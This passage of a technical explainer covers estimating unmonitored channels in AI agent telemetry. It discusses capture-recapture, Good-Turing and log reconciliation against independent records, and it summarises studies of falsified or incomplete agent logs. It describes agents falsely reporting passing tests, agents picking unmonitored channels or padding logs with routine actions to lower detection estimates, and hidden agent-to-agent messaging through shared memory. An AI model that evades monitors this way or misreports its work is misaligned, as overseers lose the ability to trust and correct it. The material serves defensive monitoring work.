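Engineers can have two teams search separately and treat the first team's discoveries as the planted items, so that nothing has to be planted. Biologists use the same method when they catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a later catch. The basic formula is called Lincoln-Petersen, after Frederick Lincoln, who described it in 1930, and C. G. Johannes Petersen, who used marking and recapture earlier.

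Suppose one team lists 40 channels and another lists 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the channels, there are 30/0.6, or 50. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common,

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

The teams know of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 channels between them, so about four are missing. Lincoln-Petersen tends to overestimate when the lists are short, and it gives no answer if they have nothing in common. Chapman's correction avoids the second problem and reduces the first:

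$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

The estimated total here is 49.8 channels, with a standard error of about 2.7. The true total could plausibly be anything from the 46 known channels to about 55.

These formulas assume that the set of channels doesn't change between searches and that the teams search independently. If both teams learned about attacks from ATT&CK, they will tend to find the same channels. Suppose there are 50 channels, and this shared background raises the overlap from 24 to 28. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate falls to 43, and the teams know of 42, so they appear to have missed one channel when they have missed eight.

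Even teams that never communicate can produce lists that overlap too much, because some channels are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 obvious channels, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team lists 50 channels, and 41 of them are on both lists. Together the teams find 59 channels and miss 41, but the estimated total is only 61, which implies that they missed 2.

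The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team looks for network channels and the other looks at files, because their lists will have little in common. It also happens if the teams use different names for the same channel and nobody notices.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since at least the 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document or piece of code again. Each inspector lists the defects they find, and the overlap between lists gives an estimate of how many remain. These estimates have often been too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, which they attributed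 to software development not fully meeting the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based partly on past experience.

However, *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) found limits to correcting new estimates by the size of earlier errors. It instead recommended a model in which some defects can be harder to find than others, and an estimator called the jackknife. For two teams, the simplest jackknife takes the total number of items found and adds half the number that only one team found. In the company's example, the teams found 46 channels, 22 of them on only one list, so the estimated total is 46 + 11, or 57, compared with 50 from Lincoln-Petersen. In the example with 100 channels, the jackknife gives 68, which is better than 61 but still far too low.

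With only two teams, "about four missing" is therefore a rough guess, more likely to be too low than too high. More teams would improve the estimate. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* examined how many inspectors it takes to get within 5% to 20% of the true number of defects. The estimators that needed the fewest inspectors were based on sample coverage, an idea from Good-Turing estimation.

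### Good-Turing estimation

Good-Turing estimation uses one sample, rather than two searches, to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a type that hasn't appeared before. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) explains that Alan Turing developed the idea while working to break the Enigma code during the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in 1953 with a different justification because he had forgotten Turing's simple demonstration of why it works.

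If $f_1$ is the number of types that appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimated probability is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

For example, the engineers sort 1,000 logged actions into types and find six types that appeared only once. An estimated 0.6% (6/1,000) of future actions will then be of types that aren't in the sample. If the agents perform a million actions in a month, that is about 6,000.

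One way to see why this works is to remove one of the 1,000 actions at random. Its type is missing from the other 999 only if it was one of the six, so the chance of that is exactly 6/1,000. Since the actions are a random sample, the removed action is much like a new one.

On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$, but a particular estimate can be too high or too low. A standard large-sample approximation also uses the number of types that appeared twice. If there are three of these, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.3%. That approximation can be poor with so few rare types. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any set of types, however common or rare they are. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

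$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

of the true probability. For 1,000 actions this is 16 percentage points, so all the engineers could guarantee is that the probability is below about 17%.

The estimate also depends on what the engineers count as a type. If they count all file writes as one type, there may be no types that appeared only once, and the estimate will then be zero. If they count every file path as its own type, most types may appear only once, and the estimate could be above 50% for the same log. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 types by activity. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The more finely they divided the recordings, the larger the estimated share of real use that fell into types with very few examples. For telemetry, it makes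 sense to count each implementation as a type, because the implementation affects whether a sensor records an action.

### Chao's lower bound

Good-Turing gives the share of future actions that will be of unseen types, but not how many such types there are. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound on that number in 1984. If $f_2$ is the number of types that appeared exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen types is at least about

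$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

With six types that appeared once and three that appeared twice, this is 36/6, so at least about six types are missing.

The formula $f_1^2/2f_2$ estimates the number of unseen types from $f_1$, the number of types seen once, and $f_2$, the number seen twice. If a type appears $\lambda$ times on average in samples of this size, its probabilities of appearing zero times, once and twice are roughly $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$. If all types have the same $\lambda$, the expected number of unseen types equals $f_1^2/2f_2$, using the expected values of $f_1$ and $f_2$. If some types are rarer than others, the expected number is larger. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and there could be many more types that were too rare to appear.

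The estimate of six missing types is a lower bound only on average, and it is unstable in small samples. If one of the six types seen once had appeared again, the estimate would have fallen to about three. If one of the three types seen twice had appeared a third time, it would have risen to nine. The engineers can conclude that their list is probably incomplete, but they shouldn't assume that exactly six types are missing.

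### Fuzzing as species discovery

Fuzzers look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer that finds no bug in a week might find one a minute later, so testers need a way to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating a fuzzer like an ecologist surveying a rainforest. Each input is an animal, and each path through the program's code is a species. If no input has caused a crash, the next one can't be more likely to cause a crash than to take a new path. A Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path can therefore give an upper limit on the remaining risk.

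Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, for a week. The totals for the first day, calculated with Chao's formula, were:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,090 |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
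| Estimated total number of paths | About 6,370 | About 5,200 |

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths without a crash, and the estimated total was 5,408. The estimate after 12 hours was therefore probably about 1,000 too high. After 24 hours, AFL appeared to have found 98% of the paths, and Böhme suggested that a tester should probably stop. That estimate was certainly too low, because AFL went on to find about 190 more paths than the estimated total.

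AFL uses inputs that reach new code to generate more inputs, so it is not a random sampler, and the chance of finding each path changes during the test. Böhme also predicted how much of the code AFL would reach. Ten minutes into the run, he predicted 71.7% for the fifteenth minute, but AFL reached 83.3%. Most of his other predictions were within a percentage point.

Later work has found errors in both directions. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach have tended to be too low. They suspect that the fuzzers' adaptive behaviour causes this, and plan to test it on artificial programs where they know the true amount of reachable code.

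Good-Turing can also greatly overestimate the chance of finding something new, because one input often reaches many new pieces of code and the usual formula counts each piece separately. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code that no other input reached. In a 24-hour run on the font library Freetype2, 59 inputs reached a total of 425 such pieces. When they ran the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code. Good-Turing would have predicted 425, and their method predicted 59. Across eight programs, their median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's, although the two methods did about equally well on the image library Libpng.

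The company could have the same problem if an unusual installation in one agent session produces 20 types of action nobody has seen before. All 20 would count as types that appeared once, even though only one unusual thing happened. Counting sessions that contain at least one such type would give a better estimate of how often something new happens.

### Unseen failures in coding agents

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, estimating how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. An ordinary 95% upper limit on this probability is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Developers are likely to check the limit repeatedly during testing and stop when it looks low enough, which gives it more chances to be too low. The paper derives an upper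 limit that has at least a 95% chance of being correct at every check, so developers can stop at any time.

In a test on about 5,000 real coding sessions, an AI model identified the failures and a clustering program sorted them into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. This is a lot of testing for a fairly weak result, since nearly one session in ten could still contain a new kind of failure.

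Using an AI model to label failures reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. This method works only if every real failure has some chance of a reliable check. If the model always misses one kind of failure and nobody ever checks those sessions, the limit can be wrong.

The method also requires each session's output to contain enough information to tell whether a failure occurred. A transcript may lack that information if the agent launched a script, and collecting more sessions of the same kind wouldn't supply it.

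### Channels that no observer can see

All of these methods miss channels that no observer can see. Such a channel has no chance of capture, so it adds nothing to the overlap between two lists or to the numbers of types that appeared once or twice.

Suppose that while the company's sensors recorded the 1,000 actions in the Good-Turing example, agents performed another 200 through a channel with no sensor. The estimate would still be 0.6%, but if the agents continued in the same way, about 17% of their future actions would be of types missing from the log. By Zhao's same-records lemma, no formula could correct the estimate using the log alone.

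In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply Good-Turing to reports from people testing software before its release. They note that a defect nobody reaches produces no reports. That is harmless for their purpose because such a defect also affects no users. An unrecorded telemetry channel also produces no data, but agents can use it thousands of times a day.

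Their "upper bound" also holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. A company that wanted a safety margin would also need a confidence limit.

Two teams that read source code and inspect permissions can find channels that leave no record in the log, so a capture-recapture estimate from their lists can cover more than a Good-Turing estimate from the log. The capture-recapture estimate still leaves out any channel that neither team would recognise, such as notes in a package store.

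### Agents that choose their channels

An agent may know which channels are unmonitored and use them only when it wants to avoid attention, whereas a fish doesn't know which nets a biologist will use. An agent could also lower the Good-Turing estimate by doing more routine work. If the agents perform 9,000 more file writes of a type already in the sample, the estimate falls from 0.6% to 0.06%, although nobody has learned anything about rare channels.

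An agent doesn't have to be evasive for this to happen. OpenAI's agents turned to the package store when they couldn't get what they needed in other ways, so a sample of easy tasks would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. They also copied each other, which violates the Good-Turing assumption that each action is an independent draw from a stable mixture. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future work. Their method can correct for an unrepresentative mix of test tasks, but only if the testers know how that mix differs from real use.

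### Showing that a list is unfinished

Shared training, uneven difficulty and invisible channels all make the estimated total too low, so a high estimate is more informative than a low one. If the two teams' lists of 40 and 30 channels had only ten in common, the combined list would have 60 channels and the estimated total would be 120. The engineers would first need to check that the teams hadn't divided up the work or used different names for the same channels. If the teams had done neither, the list would clearly be incomplete, even if the true total were far from 120. Likewise, if half of the types in a log appeared only once, the engineers would have good reason to keep looking.

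The estimates can also help teams decide where to look. If two teams found nearly all the same network channels but few of the same ways to leave a message in shared storage, another day of searching will probably find more in storage than in the network.

Error seeding can also test the searchers. Before outsiders look for hidden channels, the company could withhold a list of ten obscure channels it already knows about and count how many the outsiders find. In the earlier example, an unsuccessful search lowered the probability of a hidden channel from 20% to 2.4%, assuming a 90% chance of finding one that existed. If the outsiders find only three of the ten withheld channels, 30% is a better estimate of that chance, and the probability falls only to 15%. It should fall even less if the hidden channel is harder to find than the ten the company chose.

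## Checking a log against an independent record

Engineers with two lists of the same activity can estimate what is missing from both. They can also find which entries are missing from just one by comparing the lists entry by entry in both directions, which is called reconciliation. Reconciliation needs an independent record, meaning one written by a component that the monitored system doesn't control.

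On the company's servers, the harness logs the agents' file writes, and a kernel sensor can record them separately. Suppose that one day the harness logged 1,000 writes and the sensor recorded 1,240, with 990 in common. The harness's log is missing the 250 writes that only the sensor recorded. Most might come from scripts that agents launched, and a few from a harness that crashed before it sent its last entries. Ten writes appear only in the harness's log. Either they never happened, so the entries are fabrications, or the sensor lost its records of them. The engineers would have to check the disk to find out which.

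Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, states the comparison formally. Let $D$ be the changes an agent made and $S$ the successful changes in its log, each labelled with its action type and target. Then $D\setminus S$ contains the changes missing from the log, and $S\setminus D$ contains the log entries with no matching change. If the agent had approval to write to one file but wrote to another, the actual write is in $D\setminus S$ and the approved write is in $S\setminus D$.

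$D$ and $S$ are multisets, in which repeated items count separately. If an agent writes to the same file twice and the log has only one entry, comparing multisets reveals the missing entry, which comparing ordinary sets would not. Metere's version ignores timing and content, and it can't detect an agent reading a confidential file, because reading changes nothing. Two matching entries may also both lack fields that an investigator needs, a fidelity problem that Nian and colleagues measure separately.

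### Completeness and occurrence

Financial auditors make the same two checks. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an American auditing standard, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded transactions happened) from completeness (the accounts include every transaction they should). GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability*, a guide for auditors of US government programmes, explains how to test each one. An auditor finds missing entries by starting with source documents, such as invoices, and looking for each one in the database. To find false entries, the auditor looks for the source document behind each database entry. An auditor who works only from the database can't find a missing entry, because the database has no record of it to start from.

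GAO warns that source documents may not exist if staff typed the data directly into the system. Agents usually present the same difficulty because, as Zhao points out, an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default. According to the PCAOB's standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. More entries from the same harness would therefore do little to show that its log is complete.

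A second log file may not be independent of the first. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. If a company copies such a file to a central store, the copy will have the same omissions as the original. The agent's own summary of its work is even weaker evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session in which its log showed only file reads and text searches.

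### A signed log with a missing email

Zhao illustrates reconciliation with an invented case. A firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a person must approve it in advance. The agent logs the emails it sends, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, all three records agree. A person approved the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the right attachment to the right recipient four seconds later.

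The gateway's log has four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, which means each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changes or removes an earlier entry, the hashes no longer match. Here, they all match.

The signature and the hash chain protect the log's integrity by making changes to its entries detectable, but they don't show that the log is complete. If the fourth email was never logged, the entries for the other three still form a valid chain. The firm could also have rewritten and re-signed the whole chain without being detected, unless an outsider held a copy of an earlier hash.

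Zhao gives three possible explanations for the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, the agent probably broke the policy. But the account is shared, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, the firm might have been able to settle the question.

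In its tests, *Agent Flight Recorder* detected every edit, deletion and reordering of stored entries. But its stated goals exclude completeness, because the recorder never receives actions that bypass it.

### The *Hearsay* experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an independent record adds to the logs of real coding agents. The study ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, eight that recreated faults from real incidents and six from a standard benchmark. It included 140 runs each with the models Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 across all five harnesses, and 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on only three of them.

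They kept a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they collected the ledger at those two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and another program logged every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's log, message by message. They counted text found only in the ledger as an omission from the log, and text found only in the log as a fabrication or a rewrite. A short list of exemptions covered text that a harness legitimately adds to its own log.

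To test hash chains, one experiment added one to aider's log and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it over whatever it wrote to the log. Comparing the logs with the ledger revealed the falsification in all 28 runs.

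Next, they tested whether a careful reader could notice a false log without the ledger. They copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Three AI models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part, with three reading each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
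|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but also raised the most false alarms. If one log in ten were altered, only about 18% of the logs Gemini flagged would be altered, compared with about half of those Claude flagged. Claude had also driven the agents in these runs, which may have helped it. Dai and colleagues had revised their method of altering logs until a strong model could not reliably tell the altered copy from the original when comparing them side by side, so cruder alterations would probably be easier to notice.

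The logs still helped the three models understand the work. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But all three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither model could tell the two kinds of log apart, probably because removing a reply adds no suspicious text.

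The mechanical comparison with the ledger did much better:

| Logs tested | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs added later, two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is too low, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading the logs it was measured on. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. They set all the rules for the GPT-5.5 runs before those runs began, so those results are better evidence.

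The Wilson interval for 64 out of 66 is 90% to 99%. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 3.5%, or somewhat higher, since the runs repeated the same fourteen tasks. A comparison that never flagged anything would also raise no false alarms, so Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from the wrong task, and the comparison flagged every one.

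In another test, an AI model was given the rules and the ledger and asked to add false entries that would escape detection. It made 100 attempts. The comparison caught all 65 that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log, because it treated the ledger as a set, checking only whether it contained the sentence and not how many times. A stricter version treated the ledger as a multiset, letting each entry match only once, and caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a small repair. It also raised more false alarms, including 2 on 21 unaltered logs from cline.

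A ledger of model traffic can contain a false result if the harness also sends that result to the model. In another experiment, a modified harness reported failed tests as passed to both the model and the log, so the log agreed with the model traffic. The other half of the ledger recorded each test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes contradicted the log in all 11 runs where the harness had misreported results.

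### Tool calls missing from ordinary logs

The most important finding for telemetry coverage was a logging fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call included an unsupported argument. With GPT-5.5, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing, and nothing in the logs indicated a gap.

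SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of the 37 missing calls, so they probably had little or no effect on any files. They would still matter to someone investigating what a model had tried to do. If a model asked to delete a directory and list its files in the same reply, the log would not include the request to delete.

An ordinary canary action would probably have missed this fault, because asking an agent to write one test file usually produces one tool call, which SWE-agent logs correctly. A canary would reveal the gap only if someone thought to make the model send two calls at once. Dai and colleagues found it by comparing the log of ordinary work with the ledger.

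The number of faulty logs also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues counted unaltered logs with gaps or wrongly labelled entries that would mislead a reader. Using the same harness, SWE-agent, they found 4 in 28 with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. (The 15 is lower than 19 because this count used stricter thresholds.) A company that tested its logging with one model could therefore get much worse logs after switching to another.

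Because reconciliation checks real actions, it also avoids the question of whether test actions resemble them. But canaries have the important advantage of being able to test a route before any agent has used it. If no agent has unpacked an archive this month, comparing the two records can't show whether the harness would log that action.

Few agent systems come with an independent record. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework was its only writer, and the other thirteen kept no such log. The survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It also covers only what the frameworks provide, and an operator can add an independent record from outside, as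 Dai and colleagues did.

### Actions that bypass both records

Reconciliation can't reveal an action that is missing from both records. For example, an agent could launch a script that exchanges messages with another agent's script through shared memory. The ledger in *Hearsay* would contain the start of each script but none of the messages. The harness's log would also lack the messages, so the two records would match. By Zhao's same-records lemma, no comparison of the two records could reveal the messages.

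A broader independent record leaves fewer such gaps. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that logs the system calls of an agent and every program it starts. In one run, the log showed that a script had read its own file but had not contacted another computer or opened any of the task's files. A harness's log of the launch command couldn't establish this. To save space, the tool leaves out frequent calls that don't name a file, a host or a program. Most of these act on a file that is already open, so an investigator could see that a script had opened a file but might not see every write to it.

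### One gateway and default denial

Engineers can also reduce the number of possible routes by sending all of the agents' network traffic through one gateway that records it, and by blocking all other connections. Under this policy, called default denial, the sandbox refuses any connection that a rule doesn't explicitly allow. A route the engineers forgot should then fail to connect instead of going unrecorded, so they mainly need to test the routes they have opened.

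For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in a network namespace, an isolated copy of Linux's networking, with the logging proxy as its only way out. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Canaries can test both the gateway and the denial rule. An allowed request sent through the gateway should succeed and leave an entry in both records. An attempt to bypass the gateway should fail. Dai and colleagues ran both checks before repeating the false-log test in isolation. Direct requests to the model and to the ledger's database failed, and a request through the proxy succeeded. They also tried to forge a ledger entry using the harness's database account, and the database rejected it.

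A failed request is good evidence that the sandbox blocks traffic only if the request would otherwise have worked. If the destination is down, the canary will fail to connect even when the sandbox blocks nothing, so the engineers should also send the same request from outside the sandbox. They should try several kinds of connection, including name lookups, and repeat the tests whenever the configuration changes. Such a canary could have revealed the internet access that a misconfiguration left open during security evaluations of Claude.

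Engineers can learn something about routes they haven't tried by testing a denial rule, but how much depends on how the rule works. If the sandbox can reach outside networks only through the gateway, one failed request that tries to bypass the gateway is evidence about every other request that would bypass it. If the sandbox blocks a list of addresses, a failed request to one address is little evidence about other addresses.

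Default denial doesn't remove channels that run through the gateway. A gateway in front of OpenAI's package store would have recorded the agents' requests, but someone would still have had to recognise them as messages. The gateway can also have security flaws, as the store did, and agents on the same machine may be able to communicate without using the network.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a gateway for actions that need a credential, such as calls to an outside service. Each call needs the gateway's signature, so the gateway can record every call it signs or refuses. An agent can edit a local file without a credential, so the system labels records of such edits "runtime-reported", meaning they come only from the agent's own harness. An investigator can then see which entries have independent support. The gateway also sends a signed heartbeat, so an administrator who turns the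 gateway off leaves a detectable gap.

An outsider who relies on a gateway's log also has to trust that the operator didn't modify the gateway. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which version of the software is in use, but leaves this to future work.

Blocking everything by default can disrupt legitimate work. In the first isolated runs of the false-log test, a component of the harness could not download a list of model settings, so it limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 128,000, and seven runs ended after a single call to the model. Dai and colleagues fixed the setting and repeated the test. A busy company might instead add an exception to the blocking rule, and each exception opens another route that needs testing.

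### Faults that affect both records

Comparing two records works best when they lose events independently. Suppose the harness's log and the kernel sensor each independently lose 1% of 10,000 file writes. About 198 writes will be missing from only one record, where the comparison can find them, and about one will be missing from both. Now suppose the only losses come from a forwarder that both records share, which fails during 1% of the writes. About 100 writes will be missing from both records, and the comparison will find no differences.

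Engineers should send the log and the independent record through separate pipelines to separate stores. They should also check that canary actions appear in both, because the two would match even if both were empty.

A log and the record used to check it can share an owner as well as a pipeline. The operator in *Hearsay* ran the ledger and could have rewritten it, so Dai and colleagues asked the model provider for its own copies of the 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. In the runs they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. An AI company that monitors its own models has no outside provider to ask, so its ledger would be much weaker evidence for anyone who doubted the company.

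### Cost and privacy

The ledger in *Hearsay* added little overhead. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, but the implementation by Dai and colleagues used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept every copy. A kernel sensor that records every system call could slow a busy machine far more, as measurements by Sekar and colleagues show.

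Staff time is probably the larger expense. The basic system took about 230 lines of code, but each log format also needed its own matching rule and often its own exemptions, which a harness update could make out of date. Someone also has to investigate the mismatches. When this takes too long, the engineers can check a random sample, as GAO advises for large databases.

A second record can also duplicate customers' data, prompts and confidential files. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim, and limiting who can read them and how long the company keeps them. In the email case, the gateway can store a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment. This is enough to check whether the agent sent the approved file, but if the agent sent a different one, the hash won't reveal what was in it.

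If investigators might need the full content, the company can encrypt it. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. This restriction holds only while the operator controls what it discloses, because the system derives the keys for each batch of events from one batch key. Anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.
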